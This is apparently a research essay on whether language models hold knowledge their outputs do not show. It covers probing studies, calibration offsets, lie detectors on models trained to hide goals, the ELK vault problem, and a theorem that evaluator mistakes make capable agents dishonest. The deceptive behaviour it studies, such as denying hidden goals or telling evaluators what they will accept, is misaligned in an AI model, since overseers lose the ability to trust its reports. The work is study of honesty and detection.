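$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[\, S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a}) \,\right]$$

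$K$ is close to an AUC computed separately for each question. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

The three output scores were the probability of the answer's text, $P(a \mid q)$, the same probability corrected for length by averaging over tokens, and P(True), computed from only the probabilities of the letters "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's internal state after the model had processed the question and answer together.

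Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. They drew 1,000 answers per question and added the dataset's answer if it hadn't come up, which happened for 64% of questions. Another language model marked the answers as right or wrong. Gekhman and colleagues estimated its accuracy at over 99%, based on a manual check of 1,080 of its verdicts.

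They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model already answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. The pairing was meant to teach the probe to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe trained on a mix of questions the model could and couldn't answer might learn only which questions are easy for the model.

The probe had the highest average $K$ for every model and every type of question. Its average advantage over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative figures, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. P(True) was always the best output score, and Llama's gap is small mostly because P(True) worked so well for it.

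One of Gemma's questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Text probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
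| Stellantis | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

If we rescale each column to sum to one, as Bayes' rule would with equal likelihoods, the two correct answers together get 2% of the weight under the text probability, 47% under P(True) and 82% under the probe.

### Correct answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the list, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when they also required that no other correct answer had been sampled and that the true answer's text probability was below 0.01.

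This is a serious problem for a system that must propose hypotheses before it can weigh them. An answer with a probability of 0.3% per draw has only a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws, so the missing answers probably had lower probabilities, perhaps far lower. If an answer had a probability of one in a million, it would take about three million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

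A missing hypothesis also inflates the posterior probabilities of the others. Suppose the true hypothesis should get 60% of the probability and the wrong ones should share the other 40%. If the sampler never proposes the true one, normalization multiplies the probability of each wrong one by 2.5. The ratios among the wrong hypotheses stay correct, so comparing them can't reveal that the true one is missing.

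Better scoring helps only a little if the sampled answers stay the same. The models' single most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. Adding the true answer to the samples raised it to 32.0%, so most of the probe's possible benefit was lost because the samples didn't include the right answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already found that a probe was most useful for choosing among sampled answers when the model showed no preference for the correct one.

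Training a sampler on scores, as Hu and colleagues did, would change what it proposes. If the score includes the probability of the text, the true answer's score is so small that even a perfectly trained sampler will rarely write it. A perfect sampler would write it often if trained on the probe's score instead. But the sampler learns only from candidates that turn up in training, so the true answer has to turn up at least once. In the arithmetic experiment, this happened largely because the sampler was given 50 worked examples.

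The 9% figure may be inflated, because the probe could have partly learned to recognize the dataset's wording. In its training data, every correct answer matched that wording exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled with increased randomness, which can produce odd phrasing. The true answers that Gekhman and colleagues added later also had the dataset's wording, so such a probe would rank them too high. A baseline given only the text of the answers would show how much this matters. However, the correct answers in training were also the model's most likely answers, and a probe that had simply learned to favor likely answers would have ranked the never-sampled ones near the bottom.

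### A verdict behind a threshold

Villuri and colleagues chose a task with less room for such artifacts. Their model, Qwen3 0.6B, read a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, then answered in one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation or two swapped names, so the correct answer was known from how each item was built.

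The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A linear probe did, with an AUC of 0.964 on types of argument absent from its training data. But the model's own margin between YES and NO, which requires no probe or training, had an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually got a higher margin than invalid ones, but the model answers YES whenever the margin is positive, and every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

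Changing the decision threshold corrected most of the errors. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold of about 2.93 using 29 of the 30 argument types and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
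|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers were worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading its margin avoids that problem. The probe's remaining advantage at 8B is tiny but still statistically above zero. At 4B, a probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions the model got wrong, so even a small difference in AUC can be useful on the hardest items.

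Showing the 0.6B model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, the ranking stayed much the same, and accuracy rose to 82%. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, higher than any threshold could achieve, so the reasoning probably added some real computation.

The offset depended heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's ranking changed much less. A threshold fitted for one wording often failed for another, so a system would need to re-estimate it for each prompt format.

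Preference training can shift the margin in favor of one answer, but it doesn't seem to have created this offset. The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before any instruction tuning, while the untuned 4B model had almost none.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information about the truth, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes by comparing the margin with a probe:

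| Regime | Margin's AUC | Probe's AUC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Read the internal states |
| Absent | Low | About as low | None, because there is nothing to recover |

"Absent" here means that a linear probe finds nothing more than the margin does. A more complicated classifier might still find something.

Real models fall between the regimes. On the logic task, the 0.6B model's margin was 0.387 above chance and its probe 0.464 above, so the margin captured about 83% of the probe's advantage. The model was mostly miscalibrated, but some of its knowledge was concealed.

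A second task shows that probing recovers little when the model has formed almost no verdict. An ant starts at the center of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and then two units up, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. Each wrong position was the correct end of some other path, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, apparently because the model couldn't follow paths that long.

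On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin captured only about 43% of the probe's advantage over guessing. That share differs from the one in the logic result, although Villuri and colleagues present this as a smaller version of the same result. Output probabilities may omit the most information when the scorer can only partly solve a problem, which would be common with hard scientific hypotheses.

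The ant task was necessary because invalid conclusions in the logic task can look implausible by themselves. A probe had an AUC of 0.962 with the premises and still reached 0.817 without them. For negated sentences, it reached 0.933 without premises. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. So the model does check conclusions against premises, but the overall AUC of 0.962 overstates how well.

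The strongest warning about probes came from another version of the experiment, in which the models wrote their own conclusions. Villuri and colleagues found that a baseline using ten visible features of each answer, such as its length, format and completeness, outperformed the probe. With correctness labeled by keyword matching, the baseline had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models judged the 4B model's answers instead, the baseline scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models failed mostly by writing fragments, which can be detected from the text without using internal states. The keyword labels were also poor, marking 15.7% of conclusions as correct when the judges accepted 5.5%.

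The study covers only short artificial problems in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also didn't alter the threshold inside the network, so its explanation of why the model answers YES is based only on the output scores. A language model wrote the small changes that made conclusions invalid, but the probe did equally well when the test included 503 more changes produced by fixed rules.

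### What an offset does to a posterior

An offset that leaves the ranking intact can still ruin a posterior. Whether it does depends on how the system turns scores into weights. Suppose hypothesis $i$ has a log score $s_i$, such as the log of its prior times its likelihood, and an error adds the same constant $c$ to every log score. Normalization removes it:

$$\frac{e^{s_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{s_i}}{e^{c} \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

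With P(True), the model judges each hypothesis separately. If only the two answer words count, a margin of $m$ gives a probability of $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and an offset enters each of these probabilities before the system adds them up:

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma(m_i + c)}{\sum_j \sigma(m_j + c)}$$

The constant no longer cancels. For two hypotheses with margins of 0 and 2, the weights are:

| Offset | P(True) for each | Normalized weights |
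|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 and 0.047 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.88 | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.88 and 0.98 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.993 and 0.999 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

A probability can't exceed one, so a large positive offset pushes both values close to one and makes them nearly equal. A large negative offset exaggerates their relative difference. Good ranking is therefore not enough for Bayesian weighting. The second hypothesis ranks higher in all four rows, so AUC and Gekhman and colleagues' $K$ would be the same for each, even though the posterior ranges from an even split to odds of 7 to 1.

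Such offsets occur in Villuri and colleagues' smallest model. A conclusion exactly at the model's fitted threshold of 2.93 gets a P(YES) of 0.95. Two candidates half a unit below and above the threshold get 0.92 and 0.97, which normalize to weights of 0.49 and 0.51. Subtracting the threshold first would give weights of 0.38 and 0.62.

An offset in the likelihoods does more damage. In the access-log example, a gap has a probability of 0.9 with tampering and 0.1 without it. Suppose a system gets these likelihoods by asking "Will there be a gap tonight?", and the margin has an offset of 5. The probabilities become 0.999 and 0.943, so a gap multiplies the odds of tampering by only 1.06 instead of 9. After three nights of gaps, the probability of tampering is 0.23 when it should be above 0.99.

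The offset also makes a quiet night count too heavily against tampering. The chance of no gap becomes 0.0007 with tampering and 0.057 without it, so one quiet night counts 76 to 1 against tampering, when it should count 9 to 1. An offset towards YES therefore makes the posterior barely change when an event happens and change too much when it doesn't.

There are ways to remove an offset without labels, but each has a cost. Weighting hypotheses by their odds, $e^{m_i}$, makes the constant cancel again. But if the correct probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, normalizing the odds gives 0.99 and 0.01, which is overconfident. A better method uses the fact that the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses must add up to one if the list is complete. The system can look for the constant that makes this true:

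$$\sum_i \sigma(m_i - c) = 1$$

Margins of 0 and 2 give $c = 1$, and margins of 5 and 7 give $c = 6$. Both pairs give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, so the original offset has no effect. But the method fails if the sampler has missed the true hypothesis, because it then forces the probabilities of the wrong hypotheses to add up to one.

Scoring the text of each hypothesis avoids a shared offset. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) scored scientific hypotheses by the probability a model assigned to their text, given the background and the research question. The resulting rankings could match or beat those of much larger models asked to judge the hypotheses directly. But differences in length and phrasing add a different amount to each hypothesis's log score, and normalization doesn't remove these amounts.

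### Why the two studies disagree

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This doesn't account for the result of Gekhman and colleagues, whose measure depends only on the order of the answers, which an offset shared by all the answers doesn't change. Their P(True) also uses only two letters, so it ranks answers in the same order as the margin. They had in effect already compared the probe with the margin, and the probe still did much better.

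The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Checking a conclusion against premises uses information in the prompt, while naming the spouse of an obscure person requires information stored in the model's weights. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in *Masked by Consensus*. They used probes on a model's own internal states, or on another model's, to predict whether the first model would answer a question correctly. Both kinds of probe worked about equally well overall, which suggests that they were mostly detecting hard questions. A model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but no advantage in mathematics.

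Factual errors also don't seem to come from a single misplaced threshold. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked at questions where models of 1 to 8 billion parameters got the first token of the answer wrong. In 27–31% of these failures, a trained probe could still identify the right token from the middle layers, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels. The final scores tended to favor common words over rare ones, but removing the part of the internal state associated with word frequency fixed only 2–5% of the failures.

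Raising the right token's own support to a level typical of correct answers fixed the first token in 83–92% of cases. This correction requires knowing the answer, so it can't be a general repair. Most of the full answers were still wrong even with the first token fixed. Ruscio and Thompson also warn against equating what a probe can decode with what a model believes, because different ways of reading the same states gave conflicting results about which answers were present.

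Recall matters less when the model is shown a short list of answers. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found that probes had only a small advantage over the model's own answers on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and a larger one on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Llama 3.1 8B was right 60–68% of the time and probes 78–89%. About half the BBQ questions can't be answered from the text, but the model chose "undetermined" in only 13–27% of cases. Consistently choosing one option too rarely could be another result of a misplaced threshold, and a useful test would be to measure how much of the gap between the model and the probes a single correction closes.

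The wrong answers also came from different sources. Gekhman and colleagues sampled theirs from the model, so the model's output probabilities favored them. This makes the test hard for output scores, especially the text probability. Villuri and colleagues' invalid conclusions did not depend on what the model tended to say.

The labels "A" and "B" may also have weakened Gekhman and colleagues' version of P(True). When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margins of larger models sometimes reversed. In one arrangement, the 4B model's AUC was 0.03, an almost completely reversed ranking. P(True) was still the best output score in Gekhman and colleagues' tests, so such an extreme reversal can't have happened there in general, but P(True) might have performed closer to the probe with the words "True" and "False" as labels.

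### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested models only up to 9 billion parameters because each question needs so many samples. Other studies have since compared internal and output scores in much larger models, mostly by testing whether the scores can detect lies.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found that a probe of internal states and a score based on output probabilities performed about equally well in most cases. They picked multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. They used both methods to try to detect when the model had followed the hint instead of giving its original answer. The probe was a small transformer that read six of the model's layers and was trained on about 150,000 labeled conversations. The score needed no training and was the margin between admitting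 and denying outside help when the model was asked. From Qwen3.5 9B upwards, both were close to perfect. The probe was better on Qwen3.5 2B and on two of the Nemotron-3 models.

They also tested eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Every written answer was a denial, and the task was to separate the false denials from true denials of goals the model didn't have. The median AUC was 0.913 for the model's own margin and 0.908 for the probe.

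The result depends on which question the model is asked. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. One detector asks 50 unrelated yes–no questions after a possible lie and feeds the margins to a classifier. When a prompt told the models to lie, this method had a median accuracy of 0.81, and replacing the margins with internal states lowered it to 0.76. But on models trained to hide something, the same detector fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, while the best probe still scored 0.65. Seven of Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight models came from this study, so much of the difference probably comes from asking directly whether the last answer was truthful.

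Probes can also have misplaced thresholds. Another probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on the trained models had an AUC of 0.75 but an accuracy of only 0.52. It scored a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, but the threshold, which they had set on ordinary text, was in the wrong place. Internal scores can therefore need the same recalibration as output scores before anyone uses them as probabilities.

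Outputs can also contain almost no information about internal changes that probes detect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered the internal computation of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were indistinguishable from guessing, while linear probes detected the changes with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, against 50% for guessing. Qwen2.5 7B's output still carried some information, since its confidence in its answers had an AUC of 0.647 even though the answers themselves were at chance. A model fine-tuned for this kind of question reported the changes almost perfectly, so the information could reach the output after suitable training.

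Outsiders can't read the internal states of the largest models, but they can test whether a model produces a fact in one context and not in another. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer all four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning first. Missing one of the four questions counted as a failure to recall, so this is a much milder failure than never producing the answer in 1,000 attempts.

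Recall failures were concentrated in obscure facts and questions that reversed the order of the original text, where a search for hypotheses would need the most help. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages, nearly as many as from the most popular ones, but recalled only 63% of those it had encoded, compared with 85% for the most popular pages. Models also struggled with reversed questions, such as naming a band given where it first played, but these were no harder than other questions when the answer appeared in a list. So these models, too, can recognize some answers that they have trouble proposing.

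Calderon and colleagues suggest that seemingly hidden knowledge may be knowledge that models express only in some contexts. If so, a sampler could find more of the right hypotheses by approaching a question in several ways, without access to internal states. In models built for step-by-step reasoning, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3, it reduced the share of unrecalled facts to 11–12%.

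## Does training for accurate prediction make a network report hidden facts?

Training changes what a network reports, whereas prompting can only bring out what it is already disposed to report. We have a simple mathematical reason to expect training to produce good probabilities for events whose outcomes eventually become known.

### Why an accurate forecaster has no reason to lie

A scoring rule takes a forecast and the actual outcome and returns a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty can do no better than report their own probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Write $S(p, q)$ for the penalty that a forecaster expects when reporting $p$ while believing $q$. A strictly proper rule satisfies

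$$S(q, q) < S(p, q) \quad \text{whenever } p \neq q$$

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed the squared error in 1950 as a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. The log loss, which language models minimize when they learn to predict text, is also strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability $\theta$ and reports $q$. The expected log loss is again $L(q) = -\theta \ln q - (1-\theta)\ln(1-q)$, and its slope is

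$$L'(q) = \frac{q - \theta}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $\theta$ and positive when it is above, so the loss has a single lowest point, at $q = \theta$. For a forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7, the expected penalties are:

| Report | Log loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.42 |
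| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.30 |

Unlike the squared error, the absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 gets a lower expected absolute error by reporting 1 than by reporting 0.7.

The result also covers forecasts that depend on an input, such as a document or a set of sensor readings. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem showing that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast for each input equals the probability of the outcome given that input. So if a network's internal states contain information about a scored event that its output doesn't reflect, some other output would have a lower loss, and training favors that output. Real networks don't always reach that lower loss. The models that Balcells and colleagues tested often predicted the next letter better from their middle layers than from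 their outputs.

*AlphaBet* (2026) trains language models to forecast events, scores them on what happens, and splits a forecaster's error into two gaps. The information gap is the difference between the best forecast possible given everything available at the time and the best forecast possible given the material the model gathered. The reporting gap is the difference between that second forecast and the one the model gives. A network that was not given the vault's source code has an information gap. If a network has read the code and still reports a 98% chance that the diamond is safe, it has a reporting gap, which a proper score penalizes whenever someone opens the vault.

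A proper score favors outputs that match the world, whether or not they match the network's internal states. Suppose a network internally represents rain as 95% likely on days when it rains 70% of the time. An honest report of that belief would be 95%, but training will push the output towards 70%, and may or may not correct the internal representation. The 70% output is more useful to someone who wants a posterior. However, because the score rewards accuracy, it yields honest outputs only if the internal states are accurate too.

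The guarantee also doesn't cover questions that nobody scores. The training loss is a sum of penalties, one for each prediction that somebody can compare with an outcome. If the sensor readings enter the sum every night and the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" never does, the loss is the same whether the network answers 98% or 2%. Training on the readings will still affect the answer about the diamond, because the same weights produce that answer and the predicted readings, but the scoring rule doesn't determine in which direction.

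If a guard opened a random sample of vaults, forecasts about the diamonds would count towards the network's score. But they would be scored against what the guard records. If a thief has left a fake good enough to fool the guard, the best forecast is the probability that the guard will record a diamond, rather than the probability that a real one is there.

### What the data leave undetermined

A developer might hope to find out indirectly whether the diamond is in the vault by building that fact into the model as a variable $z$, with $z = 1$ meant to stand for "the diamond is in the vault". The network would use $z$ to predict the sensor readings, so good predictions would seem to require a good estimate of $z$.

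Suppose one sensor reports either "ok" or an alarm, and the fitted model has $p(z=1) = 0.7$, with an "ok" probability of 0.95 if $z = 1$ and 0.6 if $z = 0$. Then

$$p(\text{ok}) = 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.845$$

Now exchange the two labels:

| | Original | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| $p(z=1)$ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| $p(\text{ok} \mid z=1)$ | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| $p(\text{ok} \mid z=0)$ | 0.6 | 0.95 |
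| $p(\text{ok})$ | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| $p(z=1 \mid \text{ok})$ | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The sum for $p(\text{ok})$ has the same two terms in a different order, so the two models make the same predictions and have the same log loss, whatever the sensor reads. More readings therefore can't distinguish the models, even though after an "ok" reading one assigns a 79% chance to the diamond being in the vault and the other assigns 21%.

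Statisticians call this label swapping. With a single sensor, other changes to the model can also leave the prediction the same. A model with $p(z=1) = 0.5$ and "ok" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.79 also predicts 0.845, and its posterior is 0.53. More sensors help with this second ambiguity. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, proved that with two hidden states, three yes–no readings that are independent given the hidden state are nearly always enough to determine every number in the model apart from the labels. This is plausible because three yes–no readings have eight possible combinations, and so seven free probabilities, which matches the model's seven unknowns (one prior and six likelihoods). But having enough observed probabilities doesn't guarantee that they determine the unknowns. Allman and colleagues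 mention a model with three hidden states and four readings where 15 observed probabilities don't determine 14 unknowns.

"Nearly always" leaves out some special cases, and the vault can be one of them. If two hidden states produce exactly the same distribution of readings, the data determine only the sum of their priors. In the original vault example, an intact diamond had a prior of 0.90 and tampering had 0.02. If a perfect thief always produced normal readings, the data would determine only that the two priors sum to 0.92, and a model that gave 0.02 to the intact diamond and 0.90 to tampering would fit just as well. This is worse than label swapping because a single vault with known contents could show which label means "safe", whereas estimating how often perfect tampering happens would take a whole sample of opened vaults.

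The network may also use hidden variables that don't correspond to ours under any relabeling. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on every prediction about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. The observations are independent given the value of either agent's variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, exactly when she could work out its value from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone.

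In the proof of the "only if" part, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, because $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, because it can be determined from either of two distant regions. The presence of the diamond doesn't meet it if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are sensors that a thief can fool.

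A network may have the concept even when the guarantee fails. Wentworth and Lorell point out that today's networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, so a network that predicts the vault accurately may well represent the diamond. But accurate prediction of the sensors doesn't ensure that it does, and even where the guarantee holds, someone still has to find the function that translates Bob's variable into Alice's.

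### Two reporters with the same training score

Most proposals name the hidden fact in ordinary words and train the network on questions that people can answer. Christiano and colleagues explain what could go wrong using their version of the vault, in which an AI system controls a building full of locks, traps and other machinery. A network called the predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Those actions might protect the diamond, or they might just put a picture of it in front of the camera.

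To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must take the picture into account. So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Because nobody can supply correct answers for the cleverest tampering, the developers train the reporter on situations in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can easily tell what happened. They hope it will then answer the harder questions honestly.

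This training could produce a direct translator, a reporter that answers from the predictor's own model of the world. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's position and gives the description that fits it. The training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and gives that as the answer.

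| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A theft that people can see | No | No | No |
| A theft hidden by a picture | No | Yes | None |

If the labels are all correct, the two reporters give the same answer to every training question and so have the same loss. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies those mistakes.

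A human simulator would be a poor scorer for Bayes' rule because it underrates tampering whenever the tampering would fool a person. This error is systematic, like the understated likelihoods in the access-log example, and consistency checks would miss it if the simulated person reasons coherently.

Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for the network to answer, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. They therefore don't argue that ordinary training will produce a human simulator. But they want a training method that works however the network reasons, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe one possible network for which it fails. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

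One remedy is to penalize complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. This can fail when the predictor's model of the world is very large or unfamiliar. If the predictor represents the room in terms of physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from molecules to diamonds. The dictionary can grow without any obvious limit as predictors become more sophisticated, but the model of a person stays the same size, so the penalty can end up favoring the simulator.

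In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to ideas that overcame all the counterexamples published so far. Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that its answers shouldn't change much when the world changes slightly. In a series of thefts, for example, a robber might put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, too fast for a viewer to notice. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, so a penalty for sudden changes would count against it.

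To apply the penalty, a developer has to measure how much the world has changed, and could do so by measuring how much the predictor's internal state has changed. This can fail if the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but can greatly change the world it describes. The direct translator's answers would then have to jump after tiny changes in the internal state, and the penalty could favor the human simulator instead. The Alignment Research Center reported that it hadn't found a definition of continuity that avoids this problem.

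The counterexample shows that the remedy is not guaranteed to work on every network. The remedy could still work on real networks, which may well represent similar situations in similar ways.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this informal argument into theorems and explain why proper scoring rules don't already solve the problem. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest about a particular forecast because the forecaster will actually receive the penalty. But developers want a network that stays honest after training, when nobody is rewarding its answers, so training has to shape what the network aims for.

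They describe each situation with a causal influence diagram, a map of causes and effects that also includes decisions and rewards. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first influences the second. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent can see the fact when it decides. (Friedl and colleagues call the trained system an agent, but they say that their results also apply to systems without goals of their own, such as the Scientist AI.)

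In their main example, an AI sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and is asked whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from the sunshine to the measurements and another from the measurements to the answer. The developers see the same measurements but have no record of the sunshine, so they can't make the reward depend directly on whether the answer is true, and the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward.

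The diagram also represents changes in the world, as changes in how one part behaves while the rest stays the same. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If another weather station supplies the correct answers for the reward, the best policy is now to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if its policy is the best possible after every such change. No real system meets that standard, but they use it to separate failures of honesty from failures of skill.

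They then distinguish the true model of the world from the agent's own model. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if no other answer is more probable under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. So will a referee who ignores an excellent linesman because he wrongly believes the linesman has taken a bribe. The first referee errs because he lacks information, and the second because his model of the world is wrong.

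This definition of honesty is weaker than a posterior requires. Friedl and colleagues are concerned with systems that assert facts in ordinary language, so they count "The diamond is safe" as honest whether the agent's model gives it a probability of 51% or 99%. That difference would matter a great deal in Bayes' rule, where the odds would be about 1 to 1 in the first case and 99 to 1 in the second.

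Their positive result, Theorem 4.1, gives conditions under which honest answers and truthful answers are the same. The agent must be capable enough, and its observations must settle the question, so that anyone with a correct model would be certain of the answer. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent performing nearly optimally across enough changes in its environment must have learned nearly the right causal model. The agent's probabilities then differ from the true ones by at most a small amount, which shrinks as its performance improves. The true model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, so once that amount is below one half, the agent's model gives the correct answer a probability above one half, and the agent's best guess is correct.

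The theorem's conditions are demanding. One is that the evidence settles the answer. Three normal readings don't settle whether the diamond is safe, since they leave a 2% chance of tampering, though the vault's source code might. The theorem also assumes that the answer affects the world only through the reward, and that the best policy depends on how the world works. And a small error in a probability can greatly change the result of Bayes' rule. An error of 0.01 can turn a likelihood of 0.0001 into 0.0101, which changes the odds about a hundredfold but needn't change the best guess.

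Honesty can be the best policy even when the observations don't settle the question. If a referee earns a point for each correct call and an infallible video review checks every call, the referee does best by making whichever call seems most likely to be right. As with a scoring rule, the incentive depends on somebody being able to find out the truth.

### Evaluators who make predictable mistakes

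In practice, an evaluator, either a person or an automated check, rewards answers that match its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. By their Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent's best policy is to give the answer the evaluator will accept, which makes it an evaluation simulator.

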